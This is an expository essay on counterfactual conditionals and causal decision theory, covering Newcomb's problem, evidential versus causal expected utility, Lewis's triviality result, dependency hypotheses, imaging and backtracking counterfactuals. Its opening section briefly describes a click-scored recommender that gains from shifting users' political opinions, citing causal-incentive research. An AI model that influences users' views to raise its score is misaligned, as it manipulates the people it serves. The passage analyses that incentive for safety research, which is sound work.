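# Counterfactual conditionals in causal decision theory and in causal models of agent incentives

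## Counterfactual conditionals, expected utility and Newcomb's problem

A counterfactual conditional is a statement of the form "if A were done, C would happen", which philosophers write A □→ C. Causal decision theory (CDT), a theory of rational choice, is based on such statements. In CDT, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent did it, with everything the act does not influence held fixed. AI safety researchers also use counterfactuals to work out what an AI system would gain by changing some part of its environment. In both uses, most of the difficulty lies in deciding what else about the world to hold fixed.

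Consider a recommender, a program that picks articles for a user and is scored by clicks. The articles may shift the user's political opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next. The recommender's gain from influencing those opinions is the difference between the clicks it would collect if its articles moved the opinions as they actually do and the clicks it would collect if the same articles went out but the opinions stayed as they would have been under some other selection. If the totals differ, the influence accounts for part of the program's score, even if nobody intended it and the program has nothing like a wish. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues analyse such questions with a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. They distinguish between what an agent would benefit from controlling and what its decision can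 affect. In their example, Mr Jones waters a lawn and would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. A recommender, by contrast, can affect its user through the articles it picks.

### Expected utility and the student who does not study

An agent rarely knows for certain what an act will lead to, so decision theorists score acts by expected utility. They list the states the world might be in, give the outcome of the act in each state a number for how good it is (its utility), weight each number by a probability, and add up:

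EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

The small word "if" in that formula causes nearly all the trouble. To see why it has to be there, consider a student from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, who is wondering whether to study for an exam. Suppose she will pass. Then studying is wasted effort. Suppose she will fail. Then studying is wasted effort as well. So, she concludes, she may as well not study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, puts numbers on her situation:

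| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| She does not study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The student compares the rows one column at a time. Not studying gives her 5 rather than 1 if she passes, and −2 rather than −8 if she fails. If the probability of passing were the same for both rows, not studying would be better by between 4 and 6 points, whatever that probability was. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass. With a separate probability for each row, studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

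The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act. Probability theory already offers one way to define this dependence, the conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). It gives the right answer for the student. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses it in every case, so an act's value is the utility the agent should expect on learning that the act is done.

However, conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. In the student's case, there happens to be both evidence and influence.

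### "If he did" and "if he were to"

English has two kinds of conditional that differ in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates them with a standard pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. The indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly killed him. The subjunctive conditional "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, provided Oswald acted alone. The first is about what to conclude, given what is known about the actual world, if Oswald turns out to be innocent. The second is about how things would have gone in a different course of events.

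Philosophers mostly use "counterfactual" for all subjunctive conditionals, even those whose "if" clause is true. A doctor can say "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" to argue that Jones did take arsenic. This matters for decision theory because the "if" clauses describe an agent's options, and an agent who is still deliberating has not yet made any of them false.

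Indicative and subjunctive conditionals can also differ in probability. Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, imagines two coins from one factory. Either each coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads or each has a 0.1 chance. The two possibilities are equally likely, and neither toss affects the other. Both coins land heads with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and coin A lands heads with probability 0.5, so the conditional probability that B lands heads given that A does is 0.82. Fusco assigns that probability to the indicative "if A lands heads, B will", following a thesis proposed by Robert Stalnaker. For the subjunctive "if A were to land heads, B would", Fusco follows Brian Skyrms and averages the chance of heads on coin B over the two possible biases, which gives 0.5. The causal view treats acts rather like placing coin A heads up by hand, which reveals nothing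 about the coins' bias and so leaves the probability of heads on coin B at 0.5.

*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968) proposes an account of when a counterfactual is true. It starts from how people decide whether to believe one. They add the "if" part to their beliefs as a supposition, adjust whatever conflicts with it, and check whether the "then" part follows. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things might be. "If A, then B" is true when B holds in a world where A is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". David Lewis, who developed a rival version in the same years, allowed several worlds to tie for most similar to the actual world and required B to hold in all of them.

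Adding a detail to the antecedent of a true counterfactual can make it false. Suppose a dry match is lying in a drawer. In the most similar world where someone strikes it, the match is still dry and the room still has oxygen, so the match lights. In the most similar world where someone soaks the match overnight and then strikes it, it does not light.

Stalnaker's account is deliberately incomplete. He sets some formal conditions on which world to select (if the antecedent is already true, for instance, the selected world must be the actual one), but grants that these do not settle the choice. The rest depends on what counts as similar, which depends largely on context. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, we can say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing his ruthlessness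 or his weaponry. In the next case, a million dollars depends on the answer.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the choice, a predictor forecast what the agent would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, cares only about the money, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

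| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential calculation uses conditional probabilities, and Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) runs it at this level of accuracy. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99. Given that the agent takes both, it is there with probability 0.01. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility:

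- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On these figures, taking one box is worth ninety times as much as taking both. If the predictor's accuracy is p for both choices, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. Taking one box is therefore worth more whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

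The argument for taking both boxes does not use the probabilities. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in both cases, and by the principle of dominance, an agent should choose an act that does better than the alternative in every possible state.

But the student reasoned this way about her exam, and she was wrong. A defender of two-boxing has to explain why the same reasoning is sound here. The usual answer is that studying affects whether she passes, whereas taking a box does not affect what the predictor has already put in it. On that view, dominance reasoning is safe whenever the states are causally independent of the acts. A defender of EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts as well. They plainly are not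 in Newcomb's problem, so the defender of EDT thinks the two-boxer is repeating the student's error. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's. Although they agree about the boxes, the predictor and the odds, they disagree about which kind of dependence should count.

The chapter supports the two-boxers with a thought experiment in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both boxes. The agent already knows this, and it seems perverse to act against the known advice of a better-informed friend. EDT also has the odd consequence that its followers would pay not to look inside the box. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent hands over 100,000. An agent who has seen the contents will take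 both boxes, so refusing to pay is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a 99% predictor, paying and then taking one box has an evidential value of 890,000, against 11,000 for refusing.

One-boxers also point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The chapter's reply is that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. Likewise, the one-boxers' box was already full before they chose, which explains why they leave richer without crediting their choice. This will hardly persuade a convinced one-boxer, because the agent can still tell in advance whether each choice goes with the richer or the poorer group. Nozick reported that nearly everyone he asked was sure of the answer, but they split almost evenly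 on what it was. More than fifty years later, philosophers still have no consensus.

People are unlikely to meet Newcomb's predictor, but they can face other Newcomb-like problems, which are choices where an act is evidence for a state of the world that it does not cause. For example, tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose a smoker believes this, values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential value of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2. Under EDT, the smoker should therefore quit, despite believing that quitting does not prevent cancer. Many people who are inclined to take one box in Newcomb's problem find this conclusion much harder to accept.

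One-boxers and two-boxers rely on different kinds of conditional. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) describes one-boxers as "convinced by indicative conditionals": if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Lewis sided with the two-boxers, who rely on the counterfactual that if they took only one box, they would end up a thousand dollars poorer than if they took both. Someone can accept all of these conditionals, so the dispute is over which should guide the choice. Stalnaker had already given an answer in a 1972 letter, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He wrote that to prefer an act merely because it is evidence of something good is to change the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. He proposed keeping the expected-utility formula but reading its "if" as a counterfactual, which makes the calculation agree with dominance and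 favour taking both boxes.

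## How causal decision theory computes the value of an act

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in Stalnaker's letter in a paper called *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. For each outcome O that an act A might have, the agent takes the probability that O would come about if she did A. She multiplies it by the value she places on O, and adds up the results:

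U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The evidential formula differs only in the probability it uses:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper took U to measure how well an act serves the agent's goals, and V to measure its news value, which is how welcome it would be to learn that the act is done. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis describes how someone who chooses by V reasons. She asks which act she would most like to find out she is doing. She can get whichever news she likes by doing the corresponding act, so she does the one that would be the best news.

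Lewis compares this agent to an ostrich and works out when V recommends her policy. Suppose she can take or leave a small good worth g. She may also suffer an evil that costs her e, and nothing she does now affects whether she will. Taking the good is nevertheless a sign that the evil is coming. The news value of taking it is g − e × P(evil | take), and the news value of leaving it is −e × P(evil | leave). Leaving it therefore scores higher whenever

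P(evil | take) − P(evil | leave) > g/e

In Newcomb's problem the small good is the $1,000 and the evil is missing the $1 million, so g/e is only 0.001, which is why taking one box has the higher V even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis concluded that milder medical cases illustrate the point as well as a nearly infallible predictor does, and are harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

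Defenders of EDT answer the medical cases with what they call the tickle defence. If a gene makes a smoker want to smoke, she can notice this desire before she smokes. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. She then assigns the gene the same probability whether or not she smokes, so maximising V also leads her to smoke. Lewis accepts this for an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires completely. But he thinks a decision theory should also give the right advice for people who lack this knowledge, and who may discover what they want only by seeing what they do.

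### Newcomb's problem with the counterfactual formula

Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. To apply U, she needs the probabilities of "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there". Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of the choice between two acts when such a pair of counterfactuals is either true together or false together. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their argument that the million passes this test, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Both counterfactuals then have probability p:

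- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000 × p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. An agent who is 99% sure that the box is full values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000. If she is 99% sure that it is empty, the values are $10,000 and $11,000.

### Why the probability of a conditional is not a conditional probability

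If P(A □→ O) always equalled P(O | A), U and V would give every act the same value. A proof that Lewis published in 1976 shows that no conditional, indicative or counterfactual, can satisfy this equation in general. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) restates and extends the result. The equation has some appeal because most people, asked how likely it is that a student will pass if she studies, would give the probability of her passing given that she studies.

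Let A be "she studies" and C be "she passes". Let A → C be any conditional whose probability is supposed to equal P(C | A), both under a person's present beliefs and under any beliefs that person could come to have by learning something.

1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C).
2. Suppose someone learns that the student passes. Their new probabilities are the old ones conditional on C, and the equation must hold for these too. So P(A → C | C) equals the probability of C given both A and C, which is 1.
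3. Suppose they learn instead that she fails. By the same reasoning, P(A → C | not C) equals the probability of C given A and not C, which is 0.
4. Putting these numbers into the first line gives P(A → C) = P(C).

But the equation also requires P(A → C) to equal P(C | A). It follows that P(C | A) = P(C), so studying would be no evidence about passing. The student from the exam example passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she is as likely to study as not, her overall probability of passing is 0.55, and the equation would require 0.9 to equal 0.55. The equation can hold throughout only in trivial cases, where no suitable A makes a difference to the probability of C. This is why philosophers call Lewis's theorem a triviality result.

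Lewis's later paper deals with two objections. The first is that "she fails" may be too unspecific to be all that a person learns on some occasion, so Lewis replaces C and its negation with a finite list of detailed, mutually exclusive bodies of evidence. The probability of A → C is still 1 conditional on C and 0 conditional on each of its rivals, so the proof still works. The second objection is that sensible people never become certain of their evidence. Lewis therefore lets evidence raise the probability of C by some smaller amount x, and shows that the equation cannot hold for a whole range of values of x.

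Lewis acknowledges a loophole, which is that the conditional might mean different things to people with different beliefs. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, constructs a consistent theory of this kind, in which the meaning of "if" depends on the evidence salient in the conversation. Pruss, in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, shows that any one assignment of probabilities can be extended to include a conditional that obeys the equation. These results help those who want to keep the equation for indicative conditionals, but they do not reconcile the two decision theories. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's counterfactuals about the million both have probability p, while the corresponding conditional probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

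There is one situation in which the two kinds of probability do coincide. If A is in fact true, then A □→ S is true exactly when S is. From this Gibbard and Harper derived

P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A)

So an agent who learns that she is doing A should be as confident in the counterfactual as she had been in S conditional on A. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* applies the equation to a well-known objection to CDT by Andy Egan. In Egan's example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and also spoils their aim, and she thinks she probably doesn't have it.

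Suppose a hit is worth 10 to Mary, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. If she is 90% confident that she would hit, U gives shooting a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. If learning that she was shooting would lower her confidence of hitting to 20%, relying on the 90% seems reckless. Egan proposes that she use the 20%, which gives shooting a value of −6.

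But by Gibbard and Harper's equation, 20% is the conditional probability that EDT uses. Egan's rule then agrees with EDT in every case, including Newcomb's problem, where Egan himself thinks CDT gives the right answer. Fusco does not treat this as a clear victory for CDT. It is still plausible that an agent should use the beliefs she expects to have when she acts, and the equation may only show that this way of representing counterfactuals is flawed.

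### The hundred-dollar bet

Gibbard and Harper's formula also assumes there is a fact about which outcome each act would have. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* calls this assumption counterfactual determinacy and uses a bet to show what happens without it. An agent can buy a ticket for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. A buyer loses $99 if the coin lands heads and $100 if it doesn't, so nobody should buy the ticket.

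Now suppose that there is no fact about how the coin would land if she bought the ticket. Then "if she bought it, she would lose $99" is false, and so is "if she bought it, she would lose $100". An agent who knows this gives each of them probability zero, and the formula says

U(buy) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0

Refusing is also worth $0, so the formula permits her to buy the ticket. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.

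It is reasonable to doubt that there is such a fact. If a fair coin stays in someone's pocket, a world where it is tossed and lands heads seems exactly as similar to the actual world as one where it is tossed and lands tails. Lewis concluded that neither counterfactual is true. Stalnaker held instead that one or the other is true, but that it is indeterminate which. Gallow points out that even this is not enough for the formula, which requires a particular one of them to be true so that the agent has something to assign her probability to.

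### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's repair starts from the agent's uncertainty about what depends on what. A dependency hypothesis K is a full description of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her available acts. She gives each hypothesis a probability, works out how good the act would be if the hypothesis were true, and takes the average:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

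Lewis's example is his cat Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone. On one hypothesis, Bruce would purr loudly if Lewis brushed him, purr softly if Lewis stroked him, and not purr if Lewis left him alone. On another, Bruce would not purr whatever Lewis did. With three acts and three possible responses to each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such hypotheses. Both of the hypotheses above include the counterfactual "if I left Bruce alone, he would not purr", so only the whole pattern of counterfactuals shows whether the purring depends on what Lewis does.

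Suppose that Lewis gives the responsive Bruce probability 0.7 and the indifferent Bruce 0.3. Loud purring is worth 10, soft purring 6 and silence 0, while the effort of brushing subtracts 3 and that of stroking subtracts 1. Brushing is then worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−3) = 4, stroking is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2, and leaving Bruce alone is worth 0. Lewis's formula uses the same weights, 0.7 and 0.3, for every act. If brushing were evidence that Bruce is responsive, the 0.7 would rise in EDT's calculation for brushing but not in Lewis's.

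Lewis uses V, the news value, within each hypothesis K. This is harmless because K already specifies how the outcomes depend on the act. The act could mislead the agent only as evidence about which K is true, and the formula excludes that evidence by weighting each K by P(K) instead of P(K | A).

For chancy outcomes, Lewis uses counterfactuals about objective chances. There may be no fact about how the coin would land, but it can still be true that if the agent bought the ticket, the chance of heads would be 0.5. Buying the ticket is then worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50. If she does not know the coin's bias, she has a separate hypothesis for each possible bias and averages over them. Lewis had some misgivings about assuming that there is always a fact about what the chances would be, an assumption Gallow calls counterfactual chance determinacy.

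When there is a fact about what each act would lead to, Lewis's formula agrees with Gibbard and Harper's. Nine of the 27 hypotheses about Bruce include "if I brushed him, he would purr loudly". At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities add up to the probability of that counterfactual. Summing over hypotheses therefore gives the same total as summing over outcomes. For the general proof, Gallow also assumes that an outcome consists of an act and a state of the world, and settles everything the agent cares about.

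Lewis excludes from dependency hypotheses any counterfactual on which a different act would have had a different cause, such as "if I stroked Bruce, I would have to be in the mood that makes him purr". He also requires the "if" part and the "then" part to describe entirely distinct events. Dorst gives an example that shows why this second requirement is needed. Suppose someone's only chance ever to visit the zoo is today. If she went, it would have been true a year ago that she was a year away from going to the zoo, but if she stayed at home, it would have been false. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, a fact about last year is therefore not causally independent of what she does today. Dorst takes this as a reason to reject their definition. Lewis's requirement handles the case more simply, because being a year away from a visit is not an event distinct from the visit.

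### Skyrms's factors outside the agent's influence

Brian Skyrms reached much the same formula without starting from counterfactuals, which he thought too ambiguous to build on. In Skyrms's version, K is a full specification of the factors that the agent cannot influence, and C is a possible specification of those she can:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × V(C and K and A)]

The inner sum is the expected value of the act given one set of background factors. The outer sum averages these expected values, weighting each by the agent's present probability for that set of factors.

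The smoker who blames a gene for both smoking and cancer shows what difference this makes. Her news values were −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Suppose that 90% of people with the gene get cancer and 10% of people without it do, whether or not they smoke, and that she thinks she is as likely to have the gene as not. For Skyrms, the gene is a background factor:

- Smoking: 0.5 × (1 − 9) + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = −4
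- Abstaining: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × (−1) = −5

Skyrms's formula uses the same probability of the gene for both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by 1, the value she places on the pleasure. If we instead use the probability of the gene given each act, which is 0.875 for smoking and 0.125 for abstaining, we get the news values.

The smoker may be unsure whether the gene is outside her influence. Lewis raises this sort of difficulty about a lesion and answers it by reading "factors" broadly. The agent may not know which conditions she can affect, but she cannot affect how much influence she has over them. K therefore includes these facts about influence, and possibly the laws of nature. On this reading, Skyrms's specifications amount to Lewis's dependency hypotheses.

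Gallow proves that two theorists will assign an act the same value, even if one uses more detailed K's than the other, provided that each K together with an act fixes the chances of everything that follows, one list of K's subdivides the other, and the agent has no information about the future beyond those chances. For example, one theorist might split "she has the gene" into "she has the gene and was born on a Monday" and so on through the week. The act has the same value in each part, so the split divides the weight seven ways without changing the average. Skyrms was also willing to translate the theory back into counterfactuals, as long as the counterfactuals hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence.

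### Imaging

Howard Sobel and James Joyce use a method called imaging, which works directly on probabilities over possible worlds. To suppose that she does A, the agent takes each possible world W and asks what would be the case there if she did A. The answer is a distribution of probability, written Wᴬ, over worlds in which A is true. She moves the probability of W to those worlds, does the same for every other world, and calls the result Pᴬ:

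Pᴬ(C) = Σ P(W) × Wᴬ(C)

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

Conditional probability instead discards the worlds in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. We can compare the two procedures in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent thinks she is equally likely to make either choice and the predictor is 99% accurate.

| World | Present probability | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
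|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, no million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, no million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Imaging moves the 0.495 probability in the top row to the world where the agent takes both boxes and the million is still there, because taking the second box would not have removed it. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Imaging on taking only one box gives $500,000, so the difference is again $1,000.

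A chancy act can spread the probability of one world over several others. If a world is one where the agent doesn't buy the coin ticket, half its probability goes to worlds where she buys it and wins, and half to worlds where she buys it and loses. The ticket's value is then −$99.50, the same as under Lewis's method. According to Gallow, the two methods always agree if there is a fact about what the chances would be, the images match those chances, and the agent has no special information about the future.

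Joyce preferred imaging because he doubted that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. If someone were to have one more child than they ever actually have, what would be the chance of that child becoming a dentist? Joyce thinks the question has no answer. He therefore requires only that Pᴬ(C) lie between two limits. The lower limit is the agent's expectation of the chance that C would have, and the upper limit is 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance that "not C" would have. If the chances are determinate, the limits are equal. If the agent is sure that no chance exists, both expectations are zero, so the limits are 0 and 1 and any number between them is allowed. Imaging can therefore handle cases that Lewis's formula cannot, but in this last case it relies entirely on the agent's judgement about what would happen.

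Another difference emerged in a discussion between Lewis, Sobel and Wlodek Rabinowicz in the early 1980s, which Rabinowicz revisited nearly thirty years later in *Letters from Long Ago*. Rabinowicz showed that a seemingly obvious assumption conflicts with two of Lewis's other assumptions. The seemingly obvious one is that supposing A changes nothing in a world where A is already true, so the image of such a world is the world itself. The other two are that images are sometimes spread out and that every dependency hypothesis is compatible with every act.

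The coin ticket shows the problem. In one world, the agent doesn't buy the ticket, and that world's image is split between heads and tails. The same dependency hypothesis must also be true in some world where she does buy it, and for Lewis, worlds with the same hypothesis have the same images. The second world's image must therefore be split too, but it can't be if a world where she buys the ticket is its own image. Lewis kept the two assumptions and gave up the seemingly obvious principle that such a world is its own image. He would say that even if the agent buys the ticket and wins in a world, that world's image should still give heads a probability of 0.5.

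### Hedden's broken window

All these versions evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, and most do so in explicitly counterfactual terms. Hedden (2023) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that the name "causal decision theory" is therefore a mistake. Hedden holds that counterfactual decision theory is different from causal decision theory in the strict sense, and better.

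One of Hedden's examples is a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. An agent wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it if she does nothing. If she throws a rock too, hers will knock the other one aside and break the window. Suppose she values the broken window at 10 and the effort of throwing at −1. The window breaks either way, so the outcome is worth 9 to her if she throws and 10 if she doesn't.

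Every version of CDT tells her not to throw, and Hedden agrees with the advice. But her throw would have caused the window to break, which she wants, whereas doing nothing would not have caused it. Hedden concludes that the advice conflicts with the idea that people should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

Gallow replies that Hedden has the wrong causal relation in mind. Token causation holds between particular events, such as a throw and a breaking. Causal influence holds when one thing makes a difference to another, such as whether we catch the bus and when we arrive. The agent's throw would be a token cause of the breaking, and Gallow thinks she would be to blame and would owe the owner a new window. But whether she throws has no influence on whether the window breaks, so the breaking is not under her control. In Gallow's view, the "causal" in CDT refers to influence,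 and agents who follow the theory should ignore what they cannot influence.

Gallow admits that some of the founders described their theory carelessly. Lewis's 1981 paper opens by complaining that the usual decision theory ignores which acts tend to "cause good results", which sounds like token causation. Elsewhere, Lewis and Skyrms mostly write about influence and control, and their formulas use only those notions. The name also had a diplomatic purpose, because Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted a theory that people could accept whether or not they explained causal influence through counterfactuals.

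Hedden also raises an objection about acts that an agent values for their own sake. Someone has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. She likes walking, and she would prefer cake to jello for dessert, but dinner is already made. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that a strictly causal theory would ignore the pleasure of walking. Gallow answers with a calculation in which a walk followed by cake is worth 4, a walk followed by jello 2, sitting at home followed by cake 2, and sitting at home followed by jello 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, Lewis's formula gives walking 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and sitting 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The pleasure of walking counts because the formula uses V(A and K), the value of the act and the hypothesis together, and not just the value of the act's effects.

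Gallow seems to be right about what the formulas imply in the window and walk examples, and Hedden seems to be right about the slogan. Their remaining disagreement is small. Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula, and he suggests imaging as one option for cases without counterfactual determinacy. His main disagreement with Lewis and Skyrms is that he doubts the chances could be determinate if the outcomes aren't, and Joyce shares this doubt.

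However, Gallow's defence requires counterfactuals that hold fixed everything the choice does not influence, and ordinary English also allows a backtracking reading. Suppose someone takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. Many people can hear a true reading of both "if she had taken one box, she would have got nothing" and "if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have got the million".

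Dorst argues that the second conditional follows from the predictor's reliability. The agent should not trust a predictor in the actual world if it is often wrong in nearby possible worlds. So in the nearest world where she takes one box, the predictor has foreseen it and the million is there. Dorst values the million at 100 and the thousand at 10. If the predictor is right in every nearby world, Gibbard and Harper's own formula gives taking one box a value of 100 and taking both a value of 10.

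## What a counterfactual holds fixed about the past

A man stands on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. A bystander says that if the man had jumped, he would have died. The man disagrees, saying that he has no wish to die, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and then he would have survived. Both remarks sound true, yet they give opposite answers about whether the jump would have killed him. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow takes this example from Frank Jackson and explains it by what each speaker holds fixed. The bystander holds fixed the absence of a net and works out what would have happened after a jump, while the man holds fixed his wish to live and works out what would have had to be different beforehand for him to jump.

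The man's remark is a backtracking counterfactual, because it requires the past leading up to the jump to have been different. The bystander uses the standard reading, which leaves the past as it was. Jackson thought that the man had mistaken an indicative conditional for a counterfactual, and that the remark is false as a counterfactual. But people backtrack quite often in ordinary speech. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends taking one box, borrows an example about someone who insists on eight hours' sleep. If he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight.

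### Two readings of Newcomb's problem

The two readings differ in the same way for someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor. If she had taken one box, she would have got nothing on the standard reading and the million on the backtracking reading.

The probabilities P(A □→ O) in Gibbard and Harper's formula depend on how the counterfactual is read. Let p be the agent's probability, before she chooses, that the million is in the box.

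| Reading | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Backtracking, perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Backtracking, 99% predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the last row, we hold fixed whether the predictor is right on this occasion. Taking one box then brings the million with probability 0.99, and taking both brings only the thousand with probability 0.99. These are the same values that EDT gives. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore recommends taking both boxes only if it includes a rule against backtracking.

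Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, notes that philosophers often take the right solution to Newcomb's problem to depend on this point. John Martin Fischer disagreed and claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson calls Fischer's argument ingenious but thinks it fails.

### Lewis's similarity ordering

Lewis said that two-boxers are persuaded only by counterfactuals on the standard reading, which he had explained earlier in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979). His example there is Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks a listener can rightly accept this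 second argument, but will soon return to the first. If someone asks whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, the natural answer is no, because Jack would refuse anyway.

One could define the standard reading so that it keeps the past fixed. On this definition, we keep the actual past up to shortly before the antecedent, make the antecedent true with as little other change as possible, and let events run on according to the actual laws of nature. We have to leave a short gap before the antecedent because a match lying a foot from the matchbox must be moved there before anyone can strike it. Lewis thought this definition worked in most everyday cases. He rejected it as a general analysis because it cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about a particular time, and because it rules out time travel and precognition by definition.

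He looked instead for an ordering of worlds by similarity that would give the same results in everyday cases. Kit Fine had raised a problem for any such ordering. Suppose that in the 1970s President Nixon had a button wired to launch every missile, and nobody could have stopped the launch. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" then seems true. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fizzles out looks much more like the actual world than one in which millions die. Lewis compares four worlds in which Nixon presses the button, assuming that the actual laws are deterministic:

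| World | How it compares with the actual world |
|---|---|
| A small violation of law makes Nixon press the button, and the holocaust follows | The past matches perfectly until just before he presses it |
| No law is broken | The past differs at every moment, however far back |
| A second small violation stops the signal | The future is similar but never matches, because fingerprints, memories and a tape of the click remain |
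| A huge set of violations also removes every trace | The future soon matches perfectly again |

Fine's counterfactual is true if the first world is the nearest. Lewis therefore ranks the considerations as follows:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match with the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

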